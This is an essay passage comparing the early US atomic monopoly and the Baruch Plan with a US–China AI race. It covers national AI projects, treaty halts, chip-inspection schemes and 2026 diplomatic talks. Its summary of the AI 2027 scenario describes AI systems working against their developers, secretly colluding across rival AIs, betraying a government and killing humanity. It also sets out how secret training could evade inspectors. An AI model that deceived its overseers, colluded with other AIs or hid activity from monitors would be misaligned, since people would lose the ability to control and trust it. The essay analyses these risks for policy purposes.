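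The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, while the Western powers could field roughly ten in Europe. A policy paper that President Truman approved in November 1948 estimated that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. American planners expected to retreat, bomb Soviet industry for a long time, and then raise an army to retake Europe. In effect, the Red Army's ability to seize Western Europe served as a deterrent to an American nuclear attack.

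In 1948, the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked how much damage an atomic attack on the Soviet Union would do. The resulting Harmon Report of 1949 concluded that attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30–40% of the country's industry but would not break the population's will to fight, and might strengthen it (Gentile 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*).

In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian describes a later Russian study that came to a similar conclusion. Analysts at Sarov, the main Soviet weapons laboratory, judged that the United States would not have won a war with the roughly 1,000 fission bombs it had in 1953. They judged that by 1957, with perhaps 5,000 weapons and the hydrogen bomb, it could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert. By that estimate, American nuclear weapons became overwhelming eight years after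 the monopoly ended, when the Soviet Union could already retaliate.

The world was bipolar even while only the United States had the bomb, because each of the two leading states could deter the other from coercing it. The American monopoly still had some effect. Stalin dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan and withdrew his troops from Iran. He pressed Turkey several times for control of its straits, but dropped the demand when Turkey refused with American and British support. In June 1948 he cut the land routes to West Berlin, but he left the air corridors open, and Soviet officers kept helping to manage the flights that were defeating his blockade. He lifted it in 1949 without having stopped the creation of a West German state.

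*The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes this caution partly to fear of nuclear attack, but concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered the bomb when making decisions about Berlin. Holloway adds that Stalin did not expect war soon and thought any sign of fear would invite more pressure. The American monopoly therefore probably made him more careful about starting a war but less willing to compromise in negotiations.

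### How the Soviet Union caught up

Soviet physicists studied nuclear chain reactions from 1939 and calculated how much uranium a bomb would need, but the German invasion of June 1941 largely stopped their work. In September 1942 Stalin ordered a state project, which stayed small for the rest of the war. In May 1945 its leaders asked for only 400 more people for the main laboratory. On 20 August, two weeks after the United States bombed Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that made the bomb the state's highest priority. He told the scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, to spare no expense, although the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the programme, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

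Stalin had known about the American project for years. A British report on the bomb reached Moscow in October 1941, and Soviet intelligence told the country's leaders that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb in July 1945. But Stalin launched a crash programme only after he saw that the bomb worked and that the United States would use it.

Spies helped the Soviet programme move faster. Klaus Fuchs, a British physicist at Los Alamos, described the plutonium bomb in detail and warned of a problem with plutonium that Soviet scientists could not have found themselves, because they had no samples to study. Theodore Hall and David Greenglass were spying there at the same time, and none of the three knew about the others. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) adds the engineer Oscar Seborer, whose role stayed hidden for 70 years. Most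 of the atomic spies acted from conviction rather than for money, so higher salaries would not have stopped them.

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union vary. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995) says it probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years, while Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995) reports Holloway's view that it saved "months or even years". On these figures, a Soviet Union without spies would probably have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951, so perfect security would have prolonged the American monopoly considerably but would not have made it last.

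Getting uranium was harder for the Soviets than working out the physics. Gordin reports that Groves had secured 97% of the world's known supply, mostly from the Belgian Congo. American troops also removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from a part of Germany that they were about to hand over to the Soviets. But a Soviet search team found another 100 tons in a German town, and Kurchatov estimated that this saved a year in building his first experimental reactor. In 1946 Soviet prospectors found large deposits in East Germany, and uranium turned out to be fairly common once governments began looking for it.

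The Soviet Union also took about 200 German specialists, some of whom worked on enriching uranium. One of the specialists, Nikolaus Riehl, was a key figure in producing uranium metal for the reactors and later received the highest Soviet civilian honour. These time savings can't simply be added together, because the programme also had delays. Its first plutonium reactor had to close for a year. Kurchatov had originally aimed for a bomb in 1947, but the Soviet Union didn't test its near-copy of the American plutonium bomb until 29 August 1949.

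The Soviet test seemed shockingly early to Washington. Groves had told Congress in 1945 that another country might need up to 20 years to build a bomb. Two Manhattan Project physicists, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, predicted about five years in 1946. In September 1948 the CIA put the earliest possible date at mid-1950 and the most likely date at mid-1953. Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to give later dates. Groves knew how much uranium he controlled and how ruined Soviet industry was, but he did not allow for Stalin's willingness to sacrifice everything else for a bomb.

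None of the forecasts Gordin examines explicitly allowed for espionage. According to a history published by the CIA, the agency's analysts also left out the help of German scientists, the information the United States had published, and the great advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible. A government that misjudges how long its lead will last may postpone decisions until it is too late.

### Why the United States did not attack first

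Some American officers wanted to use the atomic monopoly before it ended. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College from 1947, counted a first strike as defence because he argued that nothing could stop a fleet of bombers and the only protection was to destroy an enemy's capacity to build one. Admiral Ralph Ofstie advocated a preventive war relying heavily on nuclear weapons in a classified memorandum, and was willing to consider a surprise attack with biological weapons if the Soviet Union seemed to be preparing one.

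In December 1947, the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the United States redefine aggression so that it could strike before an enemy did serious damage. When the Joint Chiefs forwarded the report to the White House, they bracketed the paragraphs containing this proposal so that President Truman would consider them carefully. They said the choice was his, but they did not try to discredit the proposal.

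Preventive war never became policy, partly because it offended the American belief that the country should not strike first. Gentile also notes that nobody could say which Soviet act would justify an attack, since hostile speeches seemed insufficient and waiting for an actual bomb might be too late. Truman later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns against relying too much on the memoirs, because American war plans of the time aimed to win a war rather than deter one.

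The small arsenal was another obstacle to a surprise attack. If the Harmon Report was right, such an attack would have killed huge numbers of people and started a long war without defeating the Soviet Union. American officials could not easily have targeted the Soviet atomic programme alone, because they had no agents inside the country. Those who expected the monopoly to last another five or ten years also had little reason to take that risk immediately.

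The loudest public calls for preventive war came in 1950, after the Soviet test. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews spoke of "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace", and Anderson lost his post after recommending a preventive war in an interview. By then it was too late for such a war to work. Time's *Background For War* noted that American bombers might destroy Soviet bomb factories but could hardly find the bombs, probably between 10 and 60, that were already made and hidden.

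### The Baruch Plan

The United States also proposed to end the competition by agreement. In March 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, suggested that an international authority should own or control the most important atomic facilities and materials worldwide. The authority would rely more on running the dangerous work itself than on inspecting national programmes. Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented a plan on 14 June 1946 that adopted most of this but added that violators were certain to be punished and that no member of the UN Security Council could veto the punishment.

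Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy those they had, and only then discuss how to enforce the ban. He also refused to give up the veto, which protected the Soviet Union in an organisation where most members sided with the United States. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the American plan as a way to preserve the US atomic monopoly.

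His complaint was partly justified. Under Baruch's staged timetable, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after the United States had given up its last bomb, its scientists would have known how to build another. But under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have had to surrender its only counterweight to the Red Army in return for a promise that nobody could yet check.

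The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that neither side showed any willingness to change its position over the next six months. The UN commission approved the plan on 31 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not get past the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

Soviet records suggest that better terms might not have helped. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, but says he may only have wanted to look reasonable. He had already launched a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko wrote decades later that Stalin would never have given up his own. Holloway thinks Truman could have reduced the mistrust by telling Stalin openly about the bomb in July 1945, but he too expects Stalin would still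 have wanted one.

After the talks failed, both states kept building nuclear weapons, and by 1960 the United States had about 20,000. They avoided nuclear war, but the risk was high. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) reports that President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 at between one in three and one in two.

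### Britain builds its own bomb

American state control also pushed away Britain, an ally that had contributed its early research and sent scientists to Los Alamos. The two governments had agreed during the war to cooperate, but McMahon's Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, barred Americans from sharing atomic secrets with any other country. Congress wanted to protect the American monopoly, and most of its members did not know what Roosevelt had promised the British.

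In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb. Britain tested it off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952, and the United States resumed full nuclear cooperation only in 1958. American secrecy helped to produce a third state project, and Britain spent years repeating work that its scientists had helped to do in America.

Britain might have built a bomb anyway. Its government had first decided to make one in 1941, before the Manhattan Project existed, and many ministers thought a great power needed its own. Still, exclusion meant Britain could no longer rely on a shared programme. Excluding Britain also failed to keep the secret, since Fuchs returned there in 1946 and kept passing information to Moscow.

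The British bomb did not make the world tripolar, because Britain never came close to matching either superpower. An allied AI project might likewise do little to change the contest between Washington and Beijing, while costing the allies a great deal and giving spies another target.

### How well does the precedent fit AI?

The four-year monopoly gave the United States a larger relative advantage than any in the earlier examples about AI. Its official stockpile grew 85-fold between 1945 and 1949, doubling about every seven and a half months. A four-year lead therefore amounted to more than six doublings, while a 16-fold advantage requires only four. This advantage still did not bring dominance, because 170 bombs were too few to defeat the Soviet Union. A large advantage in AI could also fail to bring dominance if it did not let the leader disable a rival's nuclear forces.

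AI might become decisive much sooner after its invention than the bomb did. An atomic bomb can't help design a better one, and the stockpile could grow only as fast as reactors and enrichment plants produced fissile material. If an intelligence explosion cut the time between first success and overwhelming power from 12 years to a few months, the United States might reach that power before a rival caught up.

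But the American government would also have to decide much faster than it did with the bomb. The UN debate on the Baruch Plan took six and a half months, as long as the present American lead in AI. The Harmon Report appeared nearly four years after the first atomic test. If the government took that long to find out what its AI could do and then choose a policy, it would have no lead left.

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern Branwen argues that once the leaders of the Manhattan Project knew Germany and Japan had no serious project, they should have asked what they would do after winning. By building the bomb, they ensured that the Soviet Union would want one. Branwen mentions the mathematician John von Neumann's call to bomb Moscow immediately, which might in theory have preserved American supremacy but was never going to happen. The Harmon Report suggests that such an attack might not have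 worked anyway. Washington had a lead but no plan for using it that the government was both able and willing to carry out, and Branwen thinks proposals for an AI race lack such a plan too.

AI is also easier to copy than the bomb was. Soviet scientists had the design of the plutonium bomb by 1945 and still needed four years to mine the uranium and build the reactors. Someone who stole a model's weights would need only chips to run them, so chips are the closest equivalent to uranium. Groves's failed attempt to control the world's uranium is a warning to anyone who relies on export controls. But prospectors could find uranium, whereas Chinese engineers have to learn how to make the machines that print advanced chips, which may take much longer.

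Keeping AI secret would also be more disruptive. In 1946 no business or household depended on atomic energy, so Congress could close the programme to foreigners without cutting off any customers. Companies all over the world already use American AI. If a national project withdrew it, allied governments would have a stronger commercial reason to pay for an alternative than Britain did.

Rivals can also follow AI more closely than Stalin could follow the Manhattan Project, because they can use the products. A sudden Chinese reaction might therefore be less likely, since Chinese leaders would have had years to get used to American progress. Yet Stalin was well informed too, and he waited until Hiroshima to respond fully. If Chinese leaders did the same, the merger of the American companies might alarm them less than the first clear demonstration that the merged project had built something they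 could not withstand.

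## Could two state-run projects agree to stop racing?

The governments running two national AI projects could agree to limit their competition. They might only promise to warn each other of serious accidents, or they might cap the size of training runs or halt frontier development. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on controlling the atomic bomb in 1946, but in 1972, when each could count the other's missiles by satellite, they began signing treaties to limit them. A similar agreement on AI would leave two leading states that were no longer racing each other.

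### How consolidation could help

Washington and Beijing would be the parties to any agreement whether or not they had merged their AI companies. A merger would mainly help each government keep its promises. To stop five private companies, the US government would need legal authority over all of them, and it would have to monitor each one and probably defend the order in court. If it ran a single project, it could order the director to stop, and it could cut off the project's chips if the director ignored the order.

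Fewer developers also means fewer chances for one of them to break a halt. If nine developers each independently had a 90% chance of complying, there would be a 39% chance that all nine complied. With two developers, it would be 81%. But a violation by one of the two would be more serious, because that project would have most of its country's chips.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit, consider a US national project that first tries to control AI development worldwide and later shifts to a halt. They think a single project could apply safeguards centrally and keep dangerous models from spreading, but they rate its risks of war, loss of control of AI and lasting authoritarian rule as high. For an internationally agreed halt, they rate the risks of war and loss of control as low and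 the risk of lasting authoritarian rule as medium. A government that started with a national project would therefore face the higher risks before it reached a halt.

Barnett and Scher would prefer governments to build an "off switch" first, the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop AI development on demand. A national project would give a government part of this capacity at home, since officials would know where the chips were and could control who used them. However, the project's leaders would still have to decide to stop. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* leaves about 400 questions for further research, including how those leaders could recognise that their strategy had become too dangerous.

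### How consolidation could get in the way

A project created to beat China would be hard to pause, as Forethought warns. Its director would have to tell Congress that the country should stop spending on work Congress had funded. Private companies can slow down with less political embarrassment. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 without asking China to do the same, and few people called it a surrender.

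Secrecy would also make an agreement harder to check. Foreign inspectors would need to enter sites guarded against foreign spies. The government might let them count chips but not read code, or it might turn them away. Either way, the rival state could not easily tell whether the government was protecting secrets or hiding a violation.

Under military control, people would see a cap on training runs as disarmament rather than company regulation, and generals would judge it by how much it might weaken them in a war. In the United States, a formal treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the Senate.

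In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Two secretive AI projects might likewise agree to limit only the activities that outsiders can detect.

Consolidation would therefore help most if both governments already wanted to stop. If they were undecided, a secret military project would make an agreement harder to reach, though easier to carry out.

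### What would inspectors have to check?

Inspectors could check chips, electricity and large training runs. Belfield finds that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods used in nuclear programmes has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He proposes registering every advanced chip under a unique identity and tracking each change of owner. Data centres would report how they used their chips, and auditors would visit to check that nobody had moved or altered them.

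An auditor could also send a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported training run. The test doesn't reveal what the chip is computing. If one registered chip in a thousand were secretly in use, testing 3,000 at random would give a 95% chance of catching at least one. But the test cannot find chips that were never registered, such as smuggled chips or chips from an undeclared factory.

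How much a government could hide depends on how much computing power a dangerous model needs. Belfield reports that 10²⁶ FLOP has become a common threshold for extra government scrutiny. About 30,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of that size in 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed. They would need roughly 40 megawatts, no more than some large factories use. Berg and Ho's imagined project would need 7.4 gigawatts, too much to be mistaken for a factory.

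Those 30,000 chips are about a thousandth of the 27 million H100-equivalents that Berg and Ho project for the United States. To rule out a secret run at the threshold, inspectors would have to account for about 99.9% of them. China has far fewer chips, so the same number would be a larger, more noticeable share of its total.

Better algorithms would make hiding easier every year. If efficiency triples annually, a model that needs 30,000 chips today will need 10,000 next year and about 3,300 the year after. If it improves tenfold a year, 300 chips will be enough after two years. The governments would have to keep lowering the threshold for inspection, which would cover more ordinary computing each time.

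Inspectors could slow this software progress by limiting experiments as well as final training runs. But many experiments are small, and reinforcement learning can look much like serving customers, because the model spends much of its time producing answers. Each state could also keep using its existing models to do research and hide any better algorithm they found, since it would fit in a short file.

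Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved greatly or developers could spread training across many sites. Barnett and Scher similarly think that outsiders can see a lot today because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that this could change. Inspections therefore look most reliable for the largest projects and least reliable for a small team working on software.

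States sometimes cheat on agreements that are hard to check. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which provided for no routine inspections, and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for almost two decades.

### How speed affects cheating

Faster AI progress would give inspectors less time to catch a violation and give the violator more to gain. Suppose that the United States has a fourfold advantage over China, roughly its current lead in effective compute, and that a 16-fold advantage would bring dominance. Both governments agree to halt, but one secretly continues at its earlier pace.

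The United States would need two more doublings to reach a 16-to-1 lead. China would need six to reach the same lead, including two to draw level.

| AI capability doubles every | Time for a cheating United States to reach a 16-fold advantage | Time for a cheating China to reach a 16-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 months | 24 months |
| 2 months | 4 months | 12 months |
| 1 month | 2 months | 6 months |
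| 2 weeks | 1 month | 3 months |

If AI capability doubled every four months, inspections every six months would catch a violation by either country before it gained a decisive advantage. If capability doubled every two months, the United States could gain that advantage between inspections. The honest country would also need time to restart its own project after discovering a violation, so inspectors would have to find the evidence well before the violator could gain a decisive advantage.

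The real deadlines might be longer, because a hidden project would have fewer chips and would probably progress more slowly. But doubling times of a few weeks would probably come from AI improving its own software, which is the hardest kind of progress to inspect.

A halt would also preserve the American lead, so China would have more to fear from the other side's cheating than the United States would. China might demand stricter inspections of American sites, or ask to catch up before the halt began. Starting level would be safer because each country would then need four doublings to dominate, or 16 months at today's pace, but the United States would have to give up its lead.

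If the governments stopped before AI could do most AI research, a cheater would make slower progress at first, and inspectors might have many months to notice. But leaders would have to accept the drawbacks of a halt while the danger still seemed remote. Waiting for stronger evidence might make it easier to agree that AI was dangerous, but much harder to check that both sides had stopped.

### The two endings of AI 2027

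*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes how a race between the United States and China might end. China is the first to consolidate its AI work. In 2026 its government brings the country's AI researchers into a project led by DeepCent, a fictional company, and concentrates new chips at one enormous site. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of a model belonging to OpenBrain, the fictional company leading the American side.

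By October 2027, DeepCent is about two months behind. OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest AI, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company executives and government officials then votes on whether to keep using it, and the story splits into two endings.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| **Who consolidates?** | China merges its projects. OpenBrain works closely with the US government, but Washington does not merge its competitors into it. | China merges its projects. Washington then uses the Defense Production Act to transfer most of the other leading American companies' compute to OpenBrain. |
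| **What happens to the lead?** | OpenBrain keeps going to protect its two-month lead. | OpenBrain spends its lead on safety, but its share of world AI compute rises from about 20% to 50%. |
| **What is the deal?** | The two countries end their arms build-up and replace their AIs with a jointly designed one. | The two countries agree to disarm gradually and switch to chips that run only AI approved under the treaty. |
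| **Who enforces it?** | The new AI, which secretly serves the old AIs' goals and later kills humanity. | A jointly designed AI, which secretly favours the United States because China's AI has betrayed its own government. |

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, consolidation lets OpenBrain give up some of its existing lead to stop and investigate Agent-4, since it will have much more compute when it starts again. The treaty that the United States and China sign still leads to a unipolar outcome, because China's government eventually falls and the United States dominates the world order that follows.

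Kokotajlo and his co-authors published long supplements defending their assumptions about compute, timelines, takeoff, security and the goals AI might develop, but no comparable defence of the treaties. They assume that two rival AIs can design a successor that both governments will accept, and that engineers can replace the world's important chips with tamper-evident ones before either side cheats. They also assume that the Chinese AI will make a secret bargain with the American one and keep it.

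The slowdown ending depends on another optimistic assumption, that OpenBrain can learn to build trustworthy AI within months. The co-authors acknowledge this and do not recommend everything the characters do. If the safety work took two years, China could overtake OpenBrain despite having less compute, unless it had agreed to wait. Neither ending tests whether human inspectors could enforce a halt, because in both the governments hand enforcement to AI systems more capable than they are.

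### An allied partnership, a joint project or a cartel

The US-led partnership that Belfield proposes would end competition between its members but leave China outside. Agreements with adversaries come in the last of the proposal's five phases. Beijing might object, as Moscow did to the Baruch Plan, that the United States wanted to secure its advantage before negotiating.

Belfield's other proposals could include China. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would promote AI research and check that countries followed common safety rules. Under a separate chip agreement, only countries that the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. He expects the system to take years or decades to build, so it would suit a slow takeoff much better than a fast one.

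Access to chips is the main reward in this system, and China may not want it enough to accept inspections. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Bessent thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind, so Beijing might still agree to inspections if Washington were willing to sell it much better chips.

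In a joint project, American and Chinese researchers would build frontier AI together. Neither government would need to fear that the other would get a better model, as long as nobody kept a secret project elsewhere. However, either could leave with copies of the weights and methods and start racing from the frontier. The United States would have to share the most, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that President Trump does not want to share the American lead with China. A joint project would also leave no independent laboratory with the skill to check its claims.

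The two governments could also form an "AI cartel", an idea that appears in the Perry World House collection that includes the papers by Kreps and Mueller. A commercial cartel limits its members' production and keeps out newcomers. In an AI cartel, the governments could keep their separate projects, accept common limits and stop other countries from reaching the frontier. They would not have to trust or like each other. The United States and the Soviet Union both backed the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons while aiming thousands of warheads at each other.

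A cartel would work better under consolidation than under the other arrangements, because two producers can agree on limits more easily than nine. But each would still be tempted to exceed its limit secretly, and countries outside the cartel would have reason to build their own AI. The cartel would also have to stop its members' companies from publishing powerful model weights. If it worked, it would keep the world bipolar, with the same two states deciding what AI everyone else could have.

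### The US-China dialogue in 2026

The American and Chinese governments have started talking about AI risks but have not agreed to slow down. On 24 September, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led it.

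The governments announced a continuing dialogue at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their almost identical statements side by side. Both promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be "in November 2026".

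The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement did not use that term.

Describing the American aims on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share ways to test advanced models before release and keep humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan contained no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out.

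Even a channel for sharing AI incidents would require some domestic control over AI companies. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each government would first have to make its major companies report serious incidents, and the governments would then have to agree on which incidents to share. A national project would make the reporting easier, though its managers might be less willing to reveal an accident to a military rival. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most that current relations allow.

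The talks also went ahead despite a new dispute over chips. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced rules to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad. China threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen three days later, and Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

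That understanding is far from an agreement that inspectors could check. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it did not appear in any written statement after the talks. China's foreign ministry spoke of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance. The promise also would not limit training, so both countries could keep it and race as fast as before.

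It is unclear whether the promised November exchange took place. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, expected it just before the Shenzhen summit, but UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month. News coverage up to early December apparently did not report that it had taken place or been postponed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
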